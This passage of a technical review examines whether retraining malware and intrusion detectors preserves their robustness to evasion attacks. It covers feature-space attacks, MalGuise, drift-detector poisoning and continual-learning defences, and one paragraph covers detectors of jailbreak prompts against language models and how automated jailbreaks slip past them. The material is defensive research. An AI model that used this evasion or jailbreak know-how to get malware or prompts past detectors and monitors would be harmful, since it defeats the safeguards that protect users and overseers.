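A more basic problem with reading the table as a test of updates is that all four schemes end in the same training year. The rows therefore differ in how much older data the model saw, whereas an update adds newer data. Testing an update would require taking, say, a model trained on data up to 2012 and one trained on data up to 2015, and comparing them on the same attacked apps from 2016. The only evidence on newer data is the correlation with the train–test gap, which, as just described, mixes ageing with robustness.

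The attacks were also weak. SPSA had a success rate of zero in all four settings, which the researchers rightly do not count as robustness. The feasibility rules had removed all of its changes to static features and 97% of its changes to dynamic features in the emulator. On real devices, they removed 43% of the changes to dynamic features, and the remaining changes were too small to matter. FGSM did better, but it followed the gradient of a linear surrogate. A random forest or a recurrent network can have weaknesses that a linear model lacks, and an update that makes the target less like the surrogate would look like a gain in robustness. The researchers describe their results as evidence about transferred feature-space attacks, not direct estimates of the detectors' robustness.

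Both metrics also include benign apps, so part of the measured attack success comes from benign apps that the attack made look malicious, which is not evasion.

None of the seven classifiers was adversarially trained, so updates had little robustness to destroy. The results fit those of McFadden and colleagues, whose unhardened detectors also changed only slightly under monthly updates, and support updating such detectors for a more modest reason. A detector that recognises more current malware will usually stop more of it under attack too, even if the attack succeeds just as often on the malware it recognises.

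Tests with more realistic changes fit this reading but don't settle it. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024) reports tests of 48 network intrusion detectors under drift, over periods of eight days and four years. The attacker altered real traffic without knowing anything about the detector. The alterations lowered detection overall, though some made the malicious traffic easier to spot. MalGuise, a program-level attack, had a low success rate against the AdvDA detector, which is also encouraging for the view.

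### Attacks that go out of date

An attacker has to attack a detector again after it is updated, even if the updated model is no harder to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested how much protection this gives. They retrained three intrusion detectors daily on a random sample of all traffic so far. On one day they computed feature-space attacks with full knowledge of each model, then used that day's gradients to attack the retrained models on the next two days.

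An attack using projected gradient descent (PGD) cut a small neural network's detection rate for malicious traffic from 100% to 50% on the first day. The outdated attack left the rate at 90% against the next day's model, and at 86% a day later. A linear support vector machine's detection rate fell to zero on the first day and returned to 100% on the second. Detection improved after the first day even though nobody had added altered traffic to the training data.

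After retraining, the linear model's accuracy under all three attacks tried matched its accuracy without any attack to three decimal places. This complete recovery is surprising because the new training sample came partly from the same traffic as the old one, so one would expect the model's weights to stay similar and the old attack to remain partly effective. Someone should repeat the result before relying on it.

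The experiment measures how much delay hurts the attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy did not recompute the attack on the retrained models, so the results don't show whether those models had become any more robust. The researchers argue that real attackers would struggle to get up-to-date gradients, which seems right for an intrusion detector that outsiders can't query. The argument is less convincing for antivirus software, which an attacker can install and test files against in private.

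Other evidence suggests that old attacks can keep working after a detector is updated. In *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), a study of commercial antivirus products, evasive changes lost only a moderate part of their effect over seven months of updates. In the tests by McFadden and colleagues, old attack policies became more successful after the updates, because the updates undid the hardening that had stopped them. An update can make an old attack fail only if it affects the weakness that the attack uses.

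### Whether updates absorb evasive files

The most attractive argument for this view is that updates are, in effect, adversarial training on attacks that people really use. An attacker finds an alteration that evades the detector and releases the altered malware. Analysts eventually notice and label some of these files, and the next update trains on them. The detector then recognises the alteration, and the attacker has to find another.

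The cycle works only if somebody notices the files and labels them correctly. There must also be enough files to change the model, and what it learns must apply to the attacker's next alteration.

The evasive files that Joyce and colleagues collected give some support to the first part. Antivirus products all missed them at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged each file in a new scan 30 or more days later, so the industry does catch up with at least some evasion. However, the collection could not include files that the industry never caught. Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if no product flags it at the later scan, a reasonable rule for building a large dataset. But malware that evades every product for long enough would be labeled benign, and an update would then train the detector to classify it as benign.

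This risk is greater when a detector supplies its own labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained on the first month caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.7%, whether people or the detector itself labelled the new prompts.

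That result is impressive for drift, which here included people inventing new attacks. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not tailor their prompts to the detector, and they attribute the success of self-labelling to the slow pace of change. They also tested the retrained detector on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that the collection lacked. Among the prompts that got harmful answers from a language model, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other. It would label the prompts it missed as benign, so further self-training would reinforce the mistake. They propose a separate monitor that tests how suspicious prompts affect a language model. This monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts, and its findings could go to human analysts.

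Malware analysts can't inspect every file, so they have to choose. If they choose the files the classifier is least certain about, they will see an altered file that barely evades detection, but not one that gets a confidently benign score. They can instead use a drift detector, a separate model that flags files unlike the training data. If it flags evasive files, analysts can include them in the next update even when the classifier gives them a confidently benign score.

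Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested whether altered malware can get past both the classifier and the drift detector. In their main setting, analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files in a month, out of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector does not rank it among those 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and can increase feature values but not reduce them.

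Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. For Windows files, the success rate rose from just under 80% at the smallest limit on changes to between 96% and 100% at the largest. With a drift detector called CADE added, making already large changes larger could lower the attack's overall success rate. CADE measures how far a file lies from typical benign and typical malicious files, and heavy alterations produced feature values unlike anything in the training data.

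Another drift detector, Transcendent, was less sensitive to heavy alterations. It evaluates files partly by their distance from the boundary between the classes, so malware pushed far onto the benign side can look like a typical benign file. On the Windows data, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal features than when it used features from a separately trained network. A drift detector that relies on the classifier's features is likely to fail on the same malware as the classifier.

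Drift detection therefore helps the cycle most against crude alterations. A subtle alteration can evade the classifier without looking unusual, so it never reaches an analyst. Yang and colleagues tested feature-space attacks and did not rebuild and run any files, so the exact rates may not carry over to working malware. They also did not test whether training on the flagged files made the classifier more robust.

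The experiment by Herzog and colleagues comes closer to testing that last step. For two of their three detectors, attacks succeeded much less often once altered malware could enter the monthly updates, so ordinary updates can at least partly counter an attack. But the team had altered every malicious app, so every malicious app that reached the analysts was an example of the attack. If only one malicious app in a hundred were altered, 400 labels a month would include very few examples. The detector's gains may not last either, since the attacker in McFadden and colleagues' study did well with unfamiliar code fragments.

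Accepting files from outside also lets attackers influence the update. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who planted altered but harmless files, all correctly labelled benign, so that the retrained models would associate the alteration with benign software. With 1,000 planted files, malware carrying the largest permitted alteration evaded the retrained Windows classifier in 91% to 100% of cases, but the same alteration worked at least as well without any planting. Against drift detectors built on a separately trained network, planting more files could even reduce the attack's overall success, because the network learned to distinguish the planted files and moved them away from typical benign ones. The simulation assumed that every file added in the update came from the attacker, which is an extreme case. Even so, it shows that correct labels alone don't guarantee a helpful update,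 since the classifier remained almost as easy to evade after retraining on many correctly labelled examples of the alteration.

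## The view that robustness must be trained into each update

The erosion and preservation views both concern how ordinary updates affect robustness as a side effect. A third view is that such side effects are too unreliable to depend on, so a detector's owner has to train on attacked files in every update. Robust active learning, which did this for Android detectors, supports this view. Adversarial domain adaptation could be a counterexample, because a detector trained to ignore the differences between old and new malware might also ignore the differences that an attacker introduces, and so need no separate defence.

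Li, Akil and Bertino tested this in April 2026 on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that Li, Iyengar and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Without a defence, AdvDA failed completely against one attack but resisted another fairly well. Training it on files modified by an attack helped only against that attack.

### How AdvDA aligns old and new malware

AdvDA first disassembles a program and extracts its control-flow graph. Each node is a block of instructions, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another as the program runs. PalmTree, a language model trained on assembly code, turns each instruction into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the block.

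Three neural networks then process the graph. The generator combines each block's vector with those of its neighbours, repeats this over three layers, and pools the results into a single vector h for the whole program. The classifier uses h to predict whether the program is malicious, and the discriminator uses it to predict whether the program belongs to the older source data or the newer target data.

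The generator and classifier train together to minimise

L_source + λ L_target + γ L_align

L_source and L_target are the classification losses on labelled programs from the two periods. L_align is the discriminator's loss with the source and target labels swapped, so it is small when the discriminator misclassifies programs. The discriminator trains on the correct labels, in alternation with the other two networks. If training succeeds, h carries enough information to separate malicious programs from benign ones, but not enough to separate old programs from new ones. For example, the long runs of storage directives in some older packed malware reveal a program's age, so the generator learns to leave them out of h.

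AdvDA works well when labels are scarce. Li, Iyengar and colleagues used malware from March to May 2024 as the source and between 20 and 500 labelled files from July or August as the target, then tested on the following month. AdvDA's F1 was 0.721 with 20 target labels and 0.824 with 500, compared with 0.687 and 0.775 for the best warm start. With 200 labels, AdvDA was about as accurate as conventional models trained on three quarters of the test month's malware (about 1,100 files).

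One of their experiments comes close to evasion. They used a tool to encrypt the September test malware, and AdvDA lost less accuracy than the alternatives did. Adding 20 encrypted August files to 100 ordinary ones in the target training set then raised its accuracy on the encrypted September files by 11%. This was a mild test, because the tool does not tailor its changes to the detector. The researchers expected training on altered files to work against real evasion attacks too, but left that to future work.

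### Why alignment leaves small changes unchecked

As with an ordinary update, no term in AdvDA's loss, including the alignment term, depends on how h changes when someone alters a file slightly. Two generators can therefore have the same AdvDA loss but differ greatly in robustness.

The earlier example with four features shows how. Suppose the source contains a malicious file (1, 1, 1, 1) and a benign file (0, 1, 1, 1). In the target, the fourth feature has disappeared, so the malicious file is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the benign one is (0, 1, 1, 0). The fourth feature reveals a file's age, and a good generator should ignore it. Let h be a single number, and let the classifier flag a file if h is above 0.5. Here are two candidates:

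h_A = x₁

h_B = x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₃)

The second and third features are equal in all four files, so both candidates give 1 for the malicious files and 0 for the benign ones. With either candidate, the classifier gets every label right and the discriminator cannot distinguish the domains, so AdvDA's loss is the same. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.3 can lower h_A for a malicious file only from 1 to 0.7, which the classifier still flags. The same attacker can lower h_B by 0.3 × (1 + 5 + 5) = 3.3, from 1 to −2.3, and the classifier then labels the file benign.

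Alignment can still affect robustness indirectly. Both candidates ignore the fourth feature, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it. But a generator that discards features may leave the verdict dependent on fewer of them, and an attacker who can erase the first feature defeats h_A with that single change.

Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, give this sensitivity a place in the theory of domain adaptation. They measure it with a local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a model's scores per unit of change in the input, within a distance ε of a given point:

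L(x, ε) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

If distance means the largest change to any one feature, the constant is 1 for h_A and 11 for h_B. Their upper limit on a model's error under attack in the target includes the term 2εL/ρ, where L is the largest such constant over the target data and ρ is a margin that the scores should keep. A separate term measures how far apart the source and target are, so an update can make that term small and still leave 2εL/ρ large.

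Alignment can serve as a defence if one of the two aligned sets consists of attacked files. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) treated ordinary malware as the source and its adversarial variants as the target. They took the features of the Android detector DREBIN, grouped those that tend to occur together, and replaced each group with a single binary feature that switches on when enough of the group is present. Code added to disguise an app usually changes scattered features, so it should switch few groups, and the altered app should stay close to the original. They used neither a discriminator nor attacked files in training.

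The gain depended heavily on what the attacker knew. When the researchers altered apps to evade the original DREBIN, the grouped version still caught 97.9% of those from a white-box attack and 94.6% of those from a black-box attack. When both attacks targeted the grouped version directly, it caught 87.0% under the black-box attack, which could make only ten queries per app, but 13.8% under the white-box attack. Sec-SVM caught 31.9% and 6.6%, respectively. The white-box attacker had to add 86 features on average to evade the grouped detector, compared with 9 for the original. The defence also lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware from 87.2% to 77.5%.

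Bostani and colleagues attribute the gain to the closer match between malware and its altered versions. But grouping also forces an attacker to change several features to flip one group, which alone could account for much of the gain, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. They derive the groups from the training data, so they recommend updating them before each regular retraining. Even a defence built into the feature set therefore needs maintenance as software changes.

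### An error bound that includes the attacker

The usual justification for aligning source and target is a theorem from 2010 by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h chosen from some class of permitted classifiers, it states that

error on target ≤ error on source + ½ d(source, target) + J

Any two permitted classifiers disagree on some share of the source files and some share of the target files. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two shares that any pair can produce. J is the lowest total error on source and target that a single permitted classifier could achieve. If the source error is 3%, half the divergence is 5% and J is 2%, the target error can't exceed 10%. AdvDA reduces the source error directly and uses its discriminator to reduce an approximation of d. Researchers usually assume that J is small.

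Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, proved a version for a classifier under attack:

error on attacked target ≤ error on source + max over permitted changes [ d(source, attacked target) + 2J(source, attacked target) ] + e

The maximum covers every way of altering the target inputs within the attacker's limits, and e accounts for the finite sample. The divergence is now between the source and the attacked target. In the four-feature example, h_B makes source and target look identical, but the attacked malicious files end up at −2.3, far from anything in the source. Making the ordinary divergence small therefore does not guarantee that the new one is small.

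J changes too. It is small only if a single classifier can get both the unaltered source and the attacked target right, which becomes harder as the attacker's limits widen. Computing it requires target labels, which Wang and colleagues assumed were unavailable. They replaced it with the model's own loss on attacked target inputs, using labels guessed by another model. Their training method, also named DART, minimises

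L(source) + max over permitted changes [ λ₁ · divergence(source, attacked target) + λ₂ · L(attacked target) ]

In practice, PGD finds the changes for each batch. The method combines adversarial training on the target with alignment between the source and the attacked target. In one test, which moved from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, the full method classified 98.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 90.8% without the divergence term and 81.2% without the loss on the attacked target.

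Wang and colleagues tested 46 source–target pairs, such as photographs paired with sketches, from four image collections. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The table gives the share of target images that each method classified correctly under the paper's strongest attack.

| | Digits | OfficeHome | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation without a defence | 53.4% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
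| Adversarial training on the source, no adaptation | 61.7% | 29.9% | 47.0% | 28.5% |
| Attacked source aligned with unaltered target | 62.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| DART with unaltered source | 74.4% | 39.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| DART with attacked source | 73.9% | 41.6% | 72.2% | 70.6% |

Models that were only adapted had almost no robustness on three of the four collections, although they classified 57% to 81% of the unaltered images correctly. Hardening the model on the source helped, but much less than hardening it on the target. This is good evidence that robustness learned from old data isn't enough once the data have changed.

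Some of the gap, however, comes from differences in accuracy on unaltered images. On VisDA, the model hardened on the source classified only 36.2% of unaltered target images correctly and 28.5% under attack, so about 79% of its correct answers survived. For DART with an unaltered source, the figure was about 91%. The model that aligned an attacked source with an unaltered target classified more unaltered images correctly (57.2%) than the model without adaptation, but only about 58% of its correct answers survived the attack. The surviving share was also lower with this kind of alignment on PACS, at about 65% compared with 72%, but hardly differed on the other two collections. Adapting to unaltered new data can apparently weaken hardening from old data, though not always.

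Missing target labels make the problem worse. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* that adding standard adversarial training to adapted models improved robustness only a little and greatly reduced clean accuracy. They attribute this to training that pushes the model to make the same prediction for an input and its attacked version. Without labels, the model can do this by changing a correct prediction on the original input to match a wrong one on the attacked version. They instead finish the adaptation first, freeze the adapted model, and train a second, robust model to reproduce its predictions on attacked inputs. Malware analysts can label at least some new files, which should reduce the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy.

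### Nine versions of AdvDA under attack

Li, Akil and Bertino adapted DART to AdvDA, replacing the guessed labels with real ones. Their dataset, MB-24+, contains Windows malware that appeared between March and December 2024 and 16,000 benign files from Windows installations and common applications. They used the March to May malware as the source throughout. For each month from July to November, they trained on the source and 500 randomly chosen labelled files from that month, then tested on the next month's malware.

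Their AdvDA treats the bytes of a program as the pixels of an image, whereas the original used control-flow graphs. It passes the image to ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on ordinary photographs. In the NDSS paper, images were the least accurate of the three representations tested.

They attacked the detectors with PGD, a white-box attack, and MalGuise, a black-box attack. PGD could change every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, or 8/255 in a stronger version. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced MalGuise in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. Guided only by the detector's output, it restructures parts of a program's control flow and inserts instructions that have no effect. When Ling and colleagues ran altered files in an isolated environment, more than 91% behaved like the originals.

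The nine models were AdvDA without a defence, six versions trained with PGD and two trained with MalGuise. All eight defended versions were trained on attacked target files and differed mainly in whether the source files were attacked too. The table omits four of the PGD versions and averages the attack success rates over the five months and three false-positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%). Clean detection is the share of unaltered malware that a model catches.

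| Attacked files used in training | PGD success, 2/255 | PGD success, 8/255 | MalGuise success | Clean detection | Training hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD (2/255), target only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD (2/255), target and source | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, target only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
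| MalGuise, target and source | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Alignment did not protect against PGD, a possibility the four-feature example suggests. Training on attacked files protected well against it but modestly reduced clean detection. A variant of this training chose the source changes that most altered the model's predictions, instead of changes that increased its classification loss. PGD succeeded against the variant at almost the same rate (3.7%), and clean detection was slightly better (69.0%). Li, Akil and Bertino recommend the variant for detectors facing white-box attacks.

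The protection did not extend far beyond the attack used in training. Increasing the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 8/255 raised PGD's success rate from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training both source and target at 8/255 reduced the success rate to 12.1%, but clean detection fell to 57.5%.

Attacking the source files as well as the target files made a large difference against PGD. This is surprising because the bound by Wang and colleagues contains only the ordinary error on the source, and on images DART did about as well with an unaltered source as with an attacked one. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that PGD changes are general enough for robustness to carry over from source to target. Another likely reason is the small number of target files. With an unaltered source, the model trains on attacked versions of only 500 files a month. Attacking the source as well adds about 3,000 malicious files, along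 with benign ones. The image experiments had much larger target sets, so attacking the source may have helped less there.

Attacking the source files did more harm than good against MalGuise. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between months, and more than halved clean detection. If the attack success rates held for all the malware that each model detects, the model trained on attacked source and target files would catch about 30% of all malware under attack by MalGuise, despite having the lowest attack success rate. AdvDA without any defence would catch 61%, and the model trained on attacked target files alone would catch 66%.

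Li, Akil and Bertino attribute the loss of clean detection to how specific MalGuise's changes are. Each change suits one program, so the attacked source files resemble neither ordinary malware nor the attacked malware of later months. Their method also replaced the unaltered source malware with altered malware instead of keeping both, so the model lost many ordinary examples to learn from. This is a simpler possible explanation, which they did not test. Adding altered files to both source and target, as the NDSS paper had proposed, might preserve clean detection but would not save much time. Each month's training took 18.4 hours, of which 17.7 were spent attacking the source files, and the whole process took 76.8 times as long as training AdvDA without a defence.

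Training with one attack did not protect models against the other. PGD succeeded every time against the models trained with MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded in 10% to 15% of cases against the six models trained with PGD, about as often as against AdvDA without a defence. The protection did not carry over because PGD makes small changes across the whole image, while MalGuise changes a few places in the program.

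However, none of the nine models was trained on both attacks, so the study shows that robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other but leaves open whether a single model could resist both. Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two specialised models side by side and flagging any file that either one detects, so that an attacker would have to evade both. But two models with false-positive rates of 1% could together flag as many as 2% of benign files, so an owner with a limit of 1% would have to raise the models' thresholds and detect somewhat less malware.

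The tests of attack success also used small and relatively easy sets of malware, because they included only files that all nine models detected without an attack. The strictest September test had 54 files, so one evasion changed the success rate by almost two percentage points. The complete failure against PGD is still clear, but the smaller differences between defences against MalGuise are uncertain.

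### Why MalGuise rarely succeeded

The 12.9% attack success rate against undefended AdvDA seems to support the preservation view. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute the rate partly to ResNet-18, which may be insensitive to changes in a few small areas of an image, and partly to the generator's alignment of old and new malware. If alignment were responsible, an ordinary AdvDA update would provide some robustness without a separate defence.

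They did not attack an unadapted model of the same design, so they can't tell whether ResNet-18 or domain adaptation made AdvDA harder to evade. To check that MalGuise was working, they ran it against MalConv, a detector that takes raw bytes as input, and the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the files. But MalConv lacks both ResNet-18 and domain adaptation, so this result doesn't separate their effects. The right comparison would be with the same ResNet-18 trained on the same source and target files without the alignment term. That term had a weight of only 0.02 in AdvDA's training, compared with 1 for the source loss and 0.5 for the target loss. This makes alignment a less likely explanation, though a small weight can still matter.

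The attack may also have been a poor match for this detector. Ling and colleagues designed MalGuise to evade detectors that use control-flow graphs, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it succeeded on 97.5% and 99.3% of the malware caught by two of them. Its success rate against MalConv was 34.4% at first, and rose to 97.8% after they restricted the inserted instructions to the kinds that had worked best. A similar adjustment for image-based detectors might raise the 12.9% considerably. Against five commercial antivirus products, the rate ranged from 11% to 75%, so detectors differ widely in how well they resist MalGuise even without a special defence.

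Applying the 12.9% to the original AdvDA would be particularly risky. That version uses control-flow graphs, which MalGuise alters directly, and extracts them with code from MAGIC, the detector that MalGuise evaded 99.3% of the time. AdvDA might do better than MAGIC because it processes the graphs differently and aligns old malware with new, but no published attack on the graph version shows whether it does.

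### A fresh start every month

The April study supports the claim that training on attacked files can restore robustness after an update, but gives less support to the stronger claim that those files must come from the newest data. All eight defended models trained on attacked target files, so the study has no model trained on attacked source files and unaltered target files. Wang and colleagues tested that combination on images, and it was clearly worse than training on attacked target data. An equivalent test on malware would take little compute with PGD. The result would matter to antivirus companies, which have far more labelled old malware than new.

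The study also provides little evidence about what happens to a hardened detector when its owner updates it. Each month, Li, Akil and Bertino trained an undefended AdvDA model on the source data and that month's 500 target files, fine-tuned it on attacked files, and tested it on the following month's malware. They then discarded the hardened model and trained a new undefended one for the next month, without reusing earlier target files. They therefore hardened a newly adapted detector in each of the five months but never updated a hardened one.

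This may be enough for an owner who can repeat the whole process. Training against PGD took about an hour a month on a single graphics card, and training against MalGuise on target files alone took less. But the process discards whatever robustness the previous month's model had. In experiments by Yang, Lee and Kim, robust domain adaptation worked much better when it began with a robustly trained model than with an ordinary one. They suggest that a robust starting model already has a small local Lipschitz constant. If the same holds for malware, continuing from last month's hardened detector could give better protection for less work, as long as adapting it to new malware does not undo the hardening first.

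## Methods that carry robustness from one update to the next

Several research groups have tried to preserve a model's robustness while its weights change, instead of hardening it again after every update. Most of them work on image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks, each with new classes of image. Most or all of the training images from earlier tasks are no longer available when the model learns a new one. The researchers then ask how well the final model classifies attacked images from the early tasks.

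### Fixing old outputs and old gradients

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Double Gradient Projection, which keeps both a model's outputs and their gradients fixed so that updates don't make the outputs steeper around old data.

Take one layer of the network. Let X contain the layer's inputs for a sample of old images, one image per row, and let ΔW be the change that an update makes to the layer's weights. Let G contain the gradients of those layer inputs with respect to the pixels of the old images. The two constraints are

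X ΔW = 0

G ΔW = 0

If every layer satisfies the first constraint, the update doesn't change the network's outputs for the old images. If every layer also satisfies the second, the update doesn't change the gradients of those outputs either, so a very small change to an old image has the same effect as before.

With enough varied images, only ΔW = 0 would satisfy the constraints exactly, so the network could learn nothing new. Ru and colleagues therefore satisfy them only approximately. After each task, they find the main directions in X and G by singular value decomposition and store them. In later tasks, they remove the part of each weight update that lies along a stored direction. They also train every task with a defence that penalises steep gradients, since otherwise there would be little robustness to preserve.

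The second constraint forbids any change to the first layer, because that layer's input is the image itself and G is therefore the identity matrix. Freezing the first layer seriously harmed later learning, so Ru and colleagues gave each task its own first layer. This requires knowing which task an image belongs to. A linear malware detector has only one layer, so the constraint would freeze it completely.

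To save computing time, they also loosened the second constraint so that it fixes only the sum of the gradients over all pixels. The four-feature detector shows that an update can meet this looser constraint and still make the detector less robust. The detector started with weights of 0.5 and a constant of −1, and the attacker could move each feature by 0.3. Suppose an update changes the weights to (0.5, 2, −1, 0.5). The malicious file (1, 1, 1, 1) still scores 1.0, the benign file (0, 1, 1, 1) still scores 0.5, and the weights still add up to 2. But their absolute values now add up to 4, so the attack lowers the malicious file's score by 1.2 and the file evades detection.

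Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the looser constraint is good enough. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over ten tasks and measured after the last one. In Permuted MNIST, each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different order. Split-CIFAR100 divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that is usually harder to resist than PGD alone.

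| | Permuted MNIST, PGD | Permuted MNIST, AutoAttack | Split-CIFAR100, PGD | Split-CIFAR100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 15.4% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| EWC (penalty on weight changes) | 43.1% | 39.4% | 23.2% | 12.6% |
| GEM (stored examples) | 75.5% | 12.1% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| GPM (first constraint only) | 72.9% | 70.4% | 36.6% | 34.4% |
| Double Gradient Projection | 81.2% | 81.6% | 39.2% | 36.6% |

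Most of the gain comes from the first constraint, which was designed for GPM only to reduce forgetting. The second constraint adds just 2.2 points under AutoAttack on the photographs, but 11.2 points on the digits. A method meant only to reduce forgetting can therefore also preserve a good deal of robustness, but these methods differ greatly. On the digits, GEM kept 96.4% clean accuracy and did well against PGD, but it failed almost completely against AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack was allowed changes only half as large.

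The attacks on photographs were also weak. AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, and PGD by at most 4/255. Ru and colleagues chose smaller limits than usual because, at the usual limits, robustness on a task dropped sharply after two or three more tasks with every method they tried, including their own.

### Copying the old model's response to an attack

*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) used the more common limit of 8/255 and a harder form of the problem, in which the model isn't given an image's task and must choose among all the classes it has learned so far.

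Cho and colleagues began by adding adversarial training to existing continual-learning methods. Adversarial training normally produces a flat loss surface, where the loss changes little when the input changes slightly. They found that training on new classes substantially altered the gradients and curvature around old images, and concluded that the flatness disappears. Their measure shows how much the surface has changed, not whether it has become steeper, but their plots for one of the existing methods do show a loss of flatness.

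Their method, FLAIR, keeps a copy of the model from before the update. Let f be the updated model, f_old the copy, x an image and x′ its attacked version. Training minimises

L_new(x′) + α · D₁( f(x′), f_old(x′) ) + β · D₂( f(x′) − f(x), f_old(x′) − f_old(x) )

The first term is the classification loss on attacked images, computed only over the new classes. An attack on an image of a new class often raises the score of some old class, and an ordinary loss would respond by pushing that old class's score down, which speeds up forgetting. The second term compares the two models' outputs for the old classes on attacked images. The third compares how far each model's outputs move when the attack is applied. For a small alteration δ,

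f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Matching the movement therefore passes on information about both slope and curvature, without the expense of computing either.

FLAIR's third term addresses the failure in the first four-feature example, where the harmful update doubled the drop in the malicious file's score under attack, from 0.6 to 1.2. The harmless alternative hardly changed the drop (0.63), so the third term would strongly favour that update.

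However, copying the old response is not always enough. When drift removed the fourth feature, the new malware scored only 0.5, so the old drop of 0.6 was enough to hide it. In that case, an update has to raise the score or make the drop smaller. FLAIR's first term is meant to do this.

Cho and colleagues measure forgetting by robust backward transfer. If RA(i, t) is the accuracy under PGD on task t after the model has learned task i, and there are T tasks, then

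R-BWT = average over t < T of [ RA(T, t) − RA(t, t) ]

If a model classifies 60% of a task's attacked images correctly just after learning that task, and 40% after the last task, its R-BWT on that task is −20 points. The next table shows the main results. Every method in it trains on attacked images. Split-CIFAR10 has five tasks of two classes each.

| | Stored images | Split-CIFAR10, AutoAttack | Split-CIFAR10, R-BWT | Split-CIFAR100, AutoAttack | Split-CIFAR100, R-BWT |
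|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 0 | 16.3% | −72.4 | 4.7% | −39.5 |
| EWC | 0 | 8.2% | −59.0 | 2.7% | −19.7 |
| FLAIR | 0 | 17.0% | −22.1 | 8.6% | −15.1 |
| Simple replay | 2,000 | 23.9% | −58.0 | 6.8% | −30.2 |
| iCaRL (replay and copying of old outputs) | 2,000 | 25.9% | −13.5 | 8.2% | −17.9 |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 27.7% | −12.1 | 13.5% | −7.9 |

FLAIR forgets much less than adversarial training alone, partly because it learns less to begin with. Without stored images, its final accuracy under PGD on Split-CIFAR10 was 18.4%. That accuracy and its R-BWT imply that it averaged at most 45% on the first four tasks just after learning them. Adversarial training alone averaged at least 72% by the same measure, then lost almost all of it. Its final accuracy was still 16.3% because it recognised the two newest classes, though little else.

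The improvement over replay is more convincing, particularly on Split-CIFAR100, where FLAIR's accuracy under AutoAttack was about twice that of simple replay, though still only 13.5%. Adding more varied versions of the training images raised it only to 14.4%, which suggests that the shortage of data in each task is only part of the problem.

Flatness can also describe how little the loss rises when the weights change. Xiao and Lyu (2024), in *Improving Data-aware and Parameter-aware Robustness for Continual Learning*, compared eight continual-learning methods and found that the models whose loss rose least also had a lower loss on attacked images. If the link is causal, one method might reduce both forgetting and vulnerability to attack. However, their attack used tiny perturbations, with a limit of 0.001.

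### Guarantees that survive a change of weights

A model can resist every attack in a test and still fail against the next one. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, instead try to prove that no alteration within a fixed limit can change the model's answer. They replace each input with a box that contains every permitted alteration, and calculate bounds on the outputs that hold for the whole box. If the box entering a layer has centre μ and half-width r, the box leaving it has

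centre Wμ + b, half-width |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the original four-feature detector, the malicious file's box has a centre of 1.0 and a half-width of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so no permitted alteration can take the score below 0.4. In a network with several classes, the answer is certain if the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class. The gap between them is the certified margin.

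SHIELD uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the classifier's weights. The hypernetwork takes a short vector that identifies the task and produces separate weights for each task. During each update, a penalty keeps the weights that the hypernetwork generates for earlier tasks close to their previous values.

For a guarantee to survive an update, Krukowski and colleagues require the outputs to move by no more than half the certified margin. The correct class stays ahead if its lower bound falls by less than half the margin and no other class's upper bound rises by more than half. But their formula measures movement only at the unaltered input, which doesn't limit how far the bounds move. The update to (0.5, 2, −1, 0.5) leaves the malicious file's score unchanged, yet the score's lower bound falls from 0.4 to −0.2, so the condition has to apply to the bounds. This problem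 affects the training method less than the theorem, because the method's penalty acts on the weights.

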